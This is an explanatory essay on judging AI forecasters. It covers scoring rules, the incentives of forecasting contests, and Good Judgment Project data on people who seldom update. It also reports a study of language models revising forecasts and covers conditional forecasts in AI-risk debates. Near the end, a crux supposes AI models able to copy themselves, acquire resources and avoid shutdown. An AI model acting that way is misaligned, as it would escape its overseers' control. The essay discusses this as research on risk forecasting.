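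The last two rows of the table show forecasters who are consistently biased in one direction. The skeptic who says 40% and 1% is too low on both groups of questions, and the booster who says 80% and 5% is too high. Both still separate the two groups as well as the unbiased forecaster does, and both easily beat the base rate judge. An observer who learns from past questions that the skeptic's 40% should be 60% and her 1% should be 3% can correct her forecasts and recover the score of 0.091. If someone says 5% on every question, no correction can bring the score below 0.16.

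Lean also has its own measure, the squared difference between a person's average forecast and the share of events that happened. Merkle and Hartman warn that it is often close to zero because squaring shrinks small differences. The skeptic who says 40% and 1% has an average forecast of 12.7% against an actual share of 20%, so the measure is only 0.005.

The measure also depends on how the organisers word the questions. A persistent skeptic leans towards "no" on "Will an AI model pass this exam by June?" and towards "yes" on "Will the exam remain unbeaten in June?" If a question set contains both kinds, the leans cancel and she looks unbiased. Merkle and Hartman point out that a base rate means little when "yes" stands for unrelated things, as it does in tournaments that mix elections, wars and share prices. Anyone measuring a lean on AI progress should first recode the answers so that "yes"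 always means faster progress.

Chance can also look like calibration error when a group of forecasts is small. If 30 events each have a 60% chance, the number that happen will typically differ from 18 by two or three. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see only 15 of them happen, which would make the forecasts appear ten points too high.

### Scoring a forecast every day

Most forecasting sites let people revise their forecasts until a question closes, so they need a rule for scoring a series of forecasts. The common rule is to score the forecast that stands on each day and average the scores. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus carry a forecast forward until its owner changes it.

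Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and resolves yes, and that news on day 40 makes this very likely. Each forecaster's score is their average daily squared error, so lower is better. A forecaster who enters 10% on the first day and never returns scores 0.81. One who moves from 10% to 90% after day 40 scores 0.33, and one who enters 90% on the first day and never returns scores 0.01. Daily scoring therefore penalizes a stale forecast for every day it is wrong and rewards a forecaster who was right from the start for every day that others took to catch up. This is consistent with *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, which defines a good forecast as an accurate prediction made earlier than other good ones.

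On questions with a deadline, a fixed forecast can lose points even if there is no news. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 and believes the yearly chance is constant. If she is right about that chance, she can expect an average daily Brier score of 0.139 by lowering her forecast as the years pass, counting days after the event as zero. If she leaves it at 50%, she can expect 0.180, about 30% worse.

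Metaculus chose daily averaging because it encourages people to keep their forecasts up to date. It acknowledges that a person with good judgement and little spare time can get a poor score because she forgot to update. It has considered scoring each person only on the forecast that stands early in a question's life, and it now has a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one specified moment, usually when the site first reveals the community's forecast. A spot score tests a non-updater's judgement better than a daily average does, though the average better reflects how useful her forecast was to someone who looked at it on a random day.

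The sites also differ in how they treat people who lose interest. Good Judgment Open doesn't allow anyone to withdraw a forecast, because people would withdraw the ones that were about to score badly. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, its users can withdraw a forecast, which stops the scoring from that moment but leaves earlier scores in place. They can also reaffirm a forecast, which records the same number with a new date and shows that they haven't forgotten it. In June 2025, Metaculus announced changes to a system that withdraws forecasts automatically.

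Both sites compare people with others who answered the same question, so a non-updater's relative score can change even when her forecast doesn't. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% on all five days of a question that resolves yes. Alex earns the same absolute score each day, but the relative score rises from 6 points on the first day to 28 on the last, because a forecaster at 20% joins and one at 60% leaves.

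### Questions that resolve early

Good Judgment Open averages a person's daily scores, subtracts the average score of the median forecaster, and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days on which the person had a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) that this kind of rule is not proper when a question can close early.

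In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and if it doesn't happen then, the question resolves no after a year. The forecaster's score is averaged over the time the question is open, so the first two weeks determine all of it if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. Forecasting too low in those weeks can therefore hurt her score much more than forecasting too high. Although she believes the chance is 10%, she gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for the two weeks and then dropping to zero.

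Metaculus fixes the weights in advance. If a question resolves early, each remaining day until its scheduled close scores zero and still counts in the average. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. Without the zeros, people could gain by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering the number later.

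The table applies both methods to the Brier score in Sempere and Lawsen's example.

| Forecast | Expected score if the average stops at the event | Expected score if the average covers the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% all year | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| 10% for two weeks, then 0% | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74% for two weeks, then 0% | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The flaw affects the scores only of people who change their forecasts. Someone who enters one number on the first day and keeps it gets the ordinary Brier score however early the question closes, so her best number is still 10%. But she ranks below a rival who exaggerates early and later moves back. On such a site, a booster who opens high on every question and later cuts the number may owe part of a good record to the scoring rule. When the average covers the whole year, the honest forecaster who updates ranks first, the honest one who doesn't ranks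 second, and the exaggerator ranks last.

Sempere and Lawsen also found that early forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 were too high, as would be expected from the flaw. They doubt that anyone exploited the flaw deliberately, and a single question is weak evidence.

### How much a score can settle

Suppose a skeptic gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045 and a booster gives it 60%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the skeptic's Brier score is 0.01 and the booster's is 0.36 (lower is better), and the outcome was 2.25 times as probable under the skeptic's forecast. This is modest evidence that 10% was nearer the truth, but it doesn't show how the skeptic chose that number, since someone who picked 10% at random would get the same score. If human-level AI does arrive by then, the outcome was 6 times as probable under the booster's forecast,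 and a careless booster gets the same score as a careful one.

A score over many questions is more informative, but separating skill from luck takes a surprising number of them. In tournaments of 100 questions that Aldous simulated, a contestant whose forecasts were typically off from the true probabilities by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average score relative to others, the leaders were lucky people who had answered fewer than five questions. The site now treats anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones.

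Both cases assume that the questions are fairly independent, but the AI capability questions in Todd's comparison were not. Metaculus gives less weight to tournament questions that overlap heavily. An observer of AI forecasts should do the same, and would probably end up with far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable either. If only 2% of the events on a list happen, someone who says 2% to everything scores about 0.02, far better than the skilled forecaster's 0.091 above, despite having no resolution. Sempere and Lawsen show that a person with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because she can expect answering to worsen her average. A persistent skeptic who comments only on the most extravagant predictions is also selecting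 easy questions, whether or not she intends to, as is a booster who predicts only that this year's models will beat last year's.

Many public forecasts don't include a number to score. "Not before 2030", the form of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, could mean a 0% chance by the end of 2029, or 2%, or 15%. If the event happens in 2029, these give Brier scores of 1, 0.96 and 0.72, and log scores of minus infinity, −3.9 and −1.9. If it doesn't happen, the claim was correct, but it gives no probability for 2031 or 2040, so an observer can't tell whether the forecaster expected the event soon after 2030 or never. A booster's "by 2030 at the latest" has the same problem. An observer can record whether such claims held up, but she has to choose the probability herself to score them.

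### Contests that reward only the winner

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if people care about their expected score. Many contests give a prize or a title to the top few, and a contestant may then do better by taking risks. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, where one believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate. The paper also describes Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 model, in which two forecasters care partly about their score and partly about coming first. Both typically state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

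A fixed extreme position can be the best way to win a forecasting contest. Suppose five independent questions each have a 20% chance of resolving yes, and ten well-informed people all say 20%. An eleventh says 0% to everything. Her expected Brier score is 0.20 against their 0.16, the worst in the contest. But if none of the five events happens, which has a 33% chance, she wins outright, while each of the others has about a 7% chance of winning on a tie-break. If the events all depend on one underlying trend, her chance could be as high as 80%. With 100 independent questions, it falls to about 0.2%. Someone who says 100% to everything has the same advantage when the true chances are 80%. Where the site carries forecasts forward each day, both do best by taking their position on the first day and keeping it.

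Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions that asked for a number. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of the five. The gain from distorting was much smaller once there were about ten questions.

Even if every contestant is honest, the winner may not be among the best. In one of Aldous's simulations, 300 people answered 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate people never won, and the winner was most often around 100th in true accuracy. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker ones made errors that happened to raise their scores. When even the best contestants were typically off by 15 points, good forecasters won more often.

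Aldous also tried a version in which half the contestants always overestimated and half always underestimated, like boosters and skeptics. An accurate contestant usually won if about as many events happened as the probabilities implied. If more or fewer happened, some of the contestants who leaned the right way did better. A contest will therefore tend to pick out boosters when AI progress is unexpectedly fast and skeptics during a slowdown.

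Witkowski and colleagues prove that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins a contest's prize, honest forecasting cannot be strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total relative score, and describes this method as essentially proper when there are enough independent questions.

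Long questions also give impatient forecasters a reason to overstate the chance of a yes, and no scoring formula removes this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on the question of whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. He said he would earn many points if it resolved yes, and that by the time it could resolve no he would probably have stopped caring. Most questions about AI milestones can also resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline, so the same incentive encourages contestants to overstate how soon AI will advance.

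An extreme, unchanging forecast in a contest may therefore be a strategy rather than a belief. One way to tell is to see how the forecaster responds to rivals. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and chosen the entry with the best chance of a prize. The best number for someone like him depends on what others submit. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, if the rival moves from 90% to 97%, the contestant who said 95% has to go higher still. A convinced skeptic or booster has no reason to move away from a rival, and will give the same number when there is no prize.

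## What did forecasting tournaments find about people who seldom update?

The best evidence on people who seldom update comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, and won. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 people took part and that the project asked them about 600 questions.

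The questions were about world politics and economics, for example whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Each of the four seasons lasted nine or ten months. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could revise a forecast any time before the question resolved. The project gave about half of them, chosen at random, an hour of forecasting training, and put some of them in teams.

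Like Good Judgment Open, the project scored each forecaster's current forecast every day on the doubled Brier scale, where a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season received a gift certificate worth $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy, so nobody earned money by updating. The most accurate 2% each season became superforecasters and worked together in teams the following season.

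### Three habits

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), studied 515 of the project's forecasters, all working alone, on 481 questions that stayed open for a median of 81 days. They measured three habits. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes per question, including the first but not repeats of the same number. Size is the average change when the number changes. Confirmation is the share of entries that repeat the previous number. Suppose someone enters 25% on whether a president will lose power, repeats it a month later, then moves to 45% and finally 9%. Her frequency is three, her average update is 28 points, and one of her four entries is a confirmation.

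Although Atanasov and colleagues had selected these forecasters for updating, the group left most of its first forecasts unchanged. On average, they answered 113 questions each and revised their forecasts on only 43. They made an average of 2.0 forecasts per question and changed them by 20 points at a time, and 19% of their entries confirmed an existing forecast. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time, but they worked in teams and had already earned the superforecaster title, so the difference reflects motivation and teamwork as well as skill.

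Someone whose first forecast happens to be right has little to change, so measuring a person's updating habits and accuracy on the same questions would be misleading. Atanasov and colleagues instead split each person's questions randomly in half, measured updating habits on one half, and used them to predict accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 50 different splits.

Update frequency had a correlation of 0.98 between the two halves of the questions, compared with 0.83 for confirmation, 0.79 for update size and 0.75 for accuracy. Both halves cover the same period, so these figures show that a person who seldom updates on one question seldom updates on others, but not that the habit lasts for years.

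The table shows the statistical model's predicted scores for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. One who is average on all three habits has a predicted score of 0.36. Lower scores are better.

| Habit | Low value | Predicted Brier score | High value | Predicted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
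| Size of an update | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the last number | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

A person who makes 1.1 forecasts per question almost never updates, and her predicted score is about 8% worse than average. This is a modest disadvantage, and an hour of training improved the predicted score by about two thirds as much. Forecasting frequency was also less informative about people with a track record, since its link with accuracy fell by about half when Atanasov and colleagues added each person's past accuracy to the model.

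### First forecasts and last forecasts

Infrequent updaters might score worse because their first forecasts are worse, or because they don't keep up with events. Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts separately. Update frequency did not predict the accuracy of first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of last ones. By contrast, people who made small updates had much better first forecasts, and their advantage had shrunk by about two thirds by the last forecast.

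In forecasting tournaments, the disadvantage of infrequent updaters was more than three times as large in the last third of a question's life as in the first third. This suggests that a non-updater's forecast can be as good as anyone else's on the day she enters it, but loses value as news arrives. An observer should therefore check the date of an unchanged forecast before considering the forecaster's reputation for stubbornness.

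The result for first forecasts compares people whose updates were of similar size. Without that adjustment, frequent updaters were already more accurate on their first forecasts. They also tend to make smaller changes, which probably explains why the two results differ.

Atanasov and colleagues also divided the forecasters into four groups by whether they updated more or less often than the median (1.6 forecasts per question) and whether their updates were larger or smaller than the median (19 points). Lower calibration error and higher resolution are better.

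| Updates | Number of people | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

People who made small, infrequent updates did about as well as people who made large, frequent ones. The infrequent updaters were slightly better calibrated but separated likely events from unlikely ones less well, as one would expect when forecasts don't reflect all the news. People who made small, frequent updates did much better than both groups.

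### Is no update the smallest update?

A small update can be a sign of justified confidence, because someone whose first forecast was good has little to correct. In the tournament data, people seemed able to tell roughly how far they needed to move. But someone who never updates did not necessarily start with a good forecast.

Data on confirmations, where people return to a question and enter the same number again, count against this view. People who often did this were slightly less accurate on both their first and last forecasts. When they did change a forecast, they did not tend to make smaller changes. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that deciding whether to change a forecast and deciding how far to change it are separate habits.

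But the evidence against confirmers is weak. Before adjusting for the other habits, the correlation between confirming and accuracy was close to zero, and the adjusted link was no longer clear once the model included intelligence and knowledge tests. Some forecasters may also have confirmed their forecasts with little thought. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 425,000 explanations that the project's forecasters attached to their forecasts, and the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appeared more than 37,000 times.

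Atanasov and colleagues also simulated smaller and larger updates. Shrinking every update by 30% made people's last forecasts about 4% worse, while enlarging every update by 20% to 30% made them 0.3% better. Accurate people therefore didn't succeed by holding back. Never updating is equivalent to shrinking every update by 100%, which is far beyond the range of the simulation, but the results suggest that it would make most people's forecasts worse.

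In this tournament, the size of a person's updates was the best sign, apart from her track record, of a good first forecast. An observer can't use this sign to judge someone who never updates, because there are no updates to measure.

### The people missing from the data

Atanasov and colleagues' main sample included only people who had updated on at least ten questions, so it excluded complete non-updaters. When they lowered the minimum to two questions, the sample grew to 832 people, and update frequency predicted accuracy almost as strongly. But people who never update have no update size, so researchers who use size in a model must either exclude these people or assign them a value. Karvetski and colleagues assigned them about 20 points, roughly the average for everyone else.

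The closest available results are for people who made 1.1 forecasts per question. If the same trend continues down to one forecast per question, the predicted Brier score is just under 0.40, hardly worse than the 0.39 above. This assumes that people who never update are otherwise like those who rarely do, which may be wrong, since many people who never update probably answered a few questions and lost interest.

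How often people updated in the tournament largely reflected their effort. Frequent updaters logged in much more often, answered more questions and clicked on more of the site's news links. They also scored higher on tests of political knowledge and open-mindedness, but not on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People who made small updates scored higher on fluid intelligence but showed no more signs of effort than others. According to Martin's summary, Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that behaviour was the best predictor of accuracy, including how many forecasts a person made per question and how long she spent thinking about each one.

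These findings therefore apply mainly to non-updaters who pay little attention. They are less informative about a well-known AI skeptic or booster who reads every new result and keeps the same view. The most similar forecasters in the tournament were the frequent confirmers, who logged in often. Their small disadvantage is the most relevant evidence on attentive people who don't change their minds, but it is weak evidence because all of them changed their forecasts on some questions.

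The training experiment gives some evidence about cause and effect because the project assigned training at random. Trained people were more accurate than untrained people, and their updates were 12% smaller. They also updated about 15% more often, although chance could explain that difference. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the benefit of training and more frequent updates for 17%, but the margin of error for the second figure includes zero.

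The experiment randomised training, but people still decided for themselves how often to update. The training also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. If that improved their first forecasts, they would have had less to correct afterwards, and their small updates would be a result of their accuracy. Randomly instructing people to update more or less often would show how much accuracy non-updaters lose by not updating, but the tournament did not do this.

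### Months and decades

A forecast about AI left unchanged for ten years is 45 times as old as the project's median question was when it closed. Infrequent updaters fell further behind as a question aged, so it is reasonable to expect a larger disadvantage over ten years. The tournament can't show how much larger, and it depends on how much relevant news arrives, which varies between fields.

The tournament's questions also favoured people who expected little to happen. Of those with a clear status quo, 77% ended with it unchanged. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, someone who always gave change a 23% chance and never updated would have scored about 0.35, close to the 0.36 predicted for an average untrained forecaster. The comparison is rough, because the forecaster would need to know the 23% in advance and some of the tournament's questions had more than two possible answers. It still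 suggests that ordinary forecasters would have found a fixed skeptical rule hard to beat in that setting. The same rule would do badly on recent questions about AI capabilities, where progress was faster than most people forecast.

Most of the questions also had deadlines, so frequent updaters could have become more accurate just by lowering their forecasts as time ran out. To check this, Atanasov and colleagues separated the questions where a deadline mattered and nothing changed from all the others. The link between update frequency and accuracy was similar in both groups, although the estimate for the other questions is based on only 165 people. Frequent updaters were therefore probably responding to news as well as to approaching deadlines.

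Small updates may also suit some subjects better than others. The tournament's news was often subtle, such as a shift in public mood or a new economic figure. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where evidence arrives rarely and in large amounts, as in clinical drug trials. AI may be closer to that case when a new model does something earlier ones could not. A forecaster who had not updated for a year might then need to make a very large change.

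Atanasov and colleagues suggest extending the idea to whole fields. Some traditional systems of medicine have given the same dietary advice for hundreds of years, so the advice can't reflect anything people have learned about food since. Modern nutrition science has swung widely on the relative dangers of fat and sugar, which may mean it has little reliable evidence. The paper has no data on either example, but an observer might use the same reasoning to compare a skeptic who has said the same thing since 2005 with a commentator who reverses position after every product launch.

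### Too much movement

The same tournament also shows that people can update too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to data from 2011 to 2014 on 3,408 forecasters and 291 events. The forecasters moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and 64% of them individually moved too much. Careless entries probably don't explain the excess, because the random errors in forecasts near 50% would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points to produce it.

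Atanasov and colleagues found that infrequent updaters had nearly twice as much excess movement as frequent ones. People who made large updates had the most, and those who made small updates had almost none.

Infrequent updaters can still move too much because the test includes the jump from their last forecast to the outcome when a question resolves. Those who made large, infrequent updates had the worst calibration of the four groups, so their first forecasts were probably too confident and were corrected in one jump at resolution.

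Overconfidence may also explain why forecasters moved too much overall even though, in the simulation, slightly larger updates improved their last forecasts. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% when the evidence supports 20%, and later moves only part of the way up. She would have done better to move further, but her total movement will still tend to be too large, because events she considers very unlikely happen more often than she expects.

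### Judging people by their reasons

Forecasters' updating habits take time to observe, and some forecasters never update, but written explanations are available from the first day. Karvetski and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations from the tournament, such as extreme confidence or the use of statistics about past events. A statistical model then combined the results into one score for predicting accuracy.

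The score had a correlation of 0.51 with a person's accuracy over a season. Karvetski and colleagues also compared it with other indicators, using 990 forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons. The third column of the table covers only the first forecast a person gave reasons for on each question, so later updates could not improve that forecast.

| Indicator | Correlation with a person's accuracy over a season | Correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts |
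|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Size of updates | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Quality of written reasons | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The whole-season figures overstate how well updating indicates good judgement. The accuracy measure covers the entire time a question is open, so people who keep their forecasts current score better. Karvetski and colleagues also multiplied it by the share of questions a person answered, which favours active people. All the correlations for single forecasts are low, partly because luck has a large effect on any one outcome. The correlation for the number of forecasts per question was the lowest of the four, which fits the finding that frequent updaters gain most of their advantage after the first forecast.

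Written reasons are better for spotting weak forecasters than for identifying the best ones. Accuracy rose steeply across the lowest third of scores for written reasons and much more slowly above that. An observer could therefore use poor reasons to discount a non-updater's forecast, but good reasons are only modest evidence that the forecast is right.

Predicting forecasters' accuracy from their explanations also worked on new people and questions. Karvetski and colleagues applied the same model to a separate experiment whose questions resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with people's accuracy. However, the typical explanation in the tournament was about 35 words long, and the forecasters had little reason to persuade anyone. None of these studies tested the method on the essays and interviews in which well-known skeptics and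 boosters explain their views.

One of the sixty patterns was a statement of what would make the forecaster change her number. Karvetski and colleagues expected forecasts with such a statement to be more accurate, but it made almost no difference. The statement can help observers spot a non-updater later, but it doesn't show that the forecaster's current number is good.

Readers can also misjudge the reasons forecasters give. In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated how useful other people's explanations were, and their ratings depended heavily on length, even though longer explanations were not associated with more accurate forecasts. The ratings' correlation with accuracy was only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model's score on the same explanations. Ratings in the 2025 experiment were better, and slightly beat the model at judging single forecasts, but not at judging forecasters.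 A long defence of an unchanged position may therefore impress readers more than it should.

### Do language models revise their forecasts?

Language models that make forecasts may also fail to update when they should. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast from 203 yes-or-no Metaculus questions matched with 1,613 news items. They asked each model for a forecast without the news and another with it, then compared the difference with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

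The models often moved too little or in the wrong direction. The best of the six matched the community's direction (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best result rose to about 49%, so the headlines contained useful information that the models had failed to turn into probabilities. When asked this way, the two larger models strongly favoured answering "no change".

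Giving the models every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, made the two larger ones agree with the community less often. Telling the models what human forecasters thought didn't measurably help either.

The design may exaggerate how little the models updated. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, so a change of three percentage points could be lost in rounding. Yuan and colleagues avoided rounding by also calculating confidence from the probabilities that the models gave to the words of their answers, and got similar results. The comparison with the community is another weakness, because human forecasters can overreact, as the Good Judgment data show. The combined forecast of a hundred or more people is probably steadier than any one person's, but it is an imperfect standard for how much a headline should change a forecast.

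The six models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results do not show how the leading models respond to news.

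## What do conditional forecasts show when the headline number does not move?

An observer who wants to know whether a forecaster is open to evidence can ask what would change her forecast. A conditional forecast is a probability for one event on the supposition that another occurs. An example is the chance of human-level AI by 2045 if an AI system runs a profitable company on its own by 2030. An unconditional forecast, or headline number, makes no such supposition. If A is the event in the headline and B is the condition, one identity ties the two kinds of forecast together:

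P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

P(A|B) is the probability of A if B occurs. The headline forecast, P(A), is the average of P(A|B) and P(A|not B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not B.

Suppose three forecasters each see a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2045 and a 20% chance that an AI system will run a company by 2030.

| Forecaster's view of the company | Chance of human-level AI if it appears | Chance if it does not | Headline |
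|---|---|---|---|
| A sign of fast progress | 42% | 2% | 10% |
| Irrelevant | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A shock that would lead governments to ban further research | 2% | 12% | 10% |

A survey that asks only for the headline number records three identical forecasts of 10%. But if the company appears, those forecasts should become 42%, 10% and 2%.

The identity also limits which forecasts a person can consistently give. Someone whose headline forecast for A is 10% can't give B a 50% chance and also give A a 30% chance if B occurs, because those two numbers alone make A at least 15% likely.

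### Two attempts at convergence

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk, first in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI risk results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. They could win prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

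Participants had a financial reason to persuade and understand each other, but neither side persuaded the other much. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

Among respondents to a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without conditions and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%. The condition reduced the ratio between the groups' medians only from about nine to six, so disagreement about timing explains a small part of the gap. The comparison is rough because the survey question didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%.

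In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. This project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle their dispute. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account, published in *Risk Analysis*. An earlier, longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), gives the detailed numbers.

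The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned group. The skeptics still expected major AI progress this century, giving a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. The concerned group gave 88%.

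The headline question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. They argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks. At each meeting, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their headline forecasts.

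The participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 37 questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For every crux, they gave the chance that it would occur and the chance of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then used the identity to calculate the chance of catastrophe if it didn't. They dropped 13 of 647 sets of answers, six because the numbers contradicted each other and seven because they implied a conditional probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

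The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Sixteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, but few credited the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three pointed to public and government reactions to AI, which grew after the release of GPT-4, and only one explicitly credited the project's discussions. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

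One skeptic revised a forecast by applying the logic of the identity. The skeptic started at one in a hundred million but saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic reasoned that "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and raised it tenfold.

Little movement is also common in adversarial collaborations between academics. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in them and classed about 34% of the answers as reporting a change in belief, 24% as reporting none and 41% as "complicated". Those researchers could run experiments on the questions they disputed, which should make agreement easier than it is on a forecast for 2100.

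### Measuring what would change a mind

Rosenberg and colleagues rate each crux by its value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to improve her headline forecast. They measure improvement by the log score, using logarithms to base 10. If the right probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, switching to *p* would raise her expected log score by

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

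Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of information is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Suppose a concerned participant gives the catastrophe a 25% probability and a crux a 20% chance of occurring. If the crux occurs, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The first change has a value of 0.0536 and the second 0.0025, so the crux's value of information (VOI) is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

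That number means little until she compares it with the most she could gain, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability at 25%, that value is 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the example to match a typical concerned participant's single best crux.

The matching example for a skeptic starts at 1% and has a crux with a 20% chance of occurring. She will move to 3.37% if it occurs and 0.41% if it doesn't. The crux's value of information (VOI) is only 0.0023, but that is more than 9% of the maximum, because knowing the outcome in advance would be worth just 0.024 to someone so nearly certain.

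Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from whether US growth averages 4% a year until 2030 or whether the US government requires testing before AI systems are released.

A related measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), applies to two people who disagree. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, the gap between them is G = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). This is what each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, added together. Then

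VOD = G now − [*c* × G if C occurs + (1 − *c*) × G if C does not occur]

Here *c* is a combined probability for the crux, which Rosenberg and colleagues calculate from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive VOD means the answer is expected to bring the two people's forecasts closer together, and a negative one means the opposite.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows the pair with the median result on this crux, under the aliases the study gave them.

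| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux occurs | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, headline | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if the crux occurs | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of the crux is 22%, and the VOD, on a logarithmic measure, is about 5% of the present gap. The expected difference falls from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they applied the logarithmic 5% to the difference in percentage points.

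Yael and Blake would mostly converge because nothing happened. If METR finds these abilities, they will be further apart than before. If it doesn't, Yael will become a little less worried and Blake's view will hardly change.

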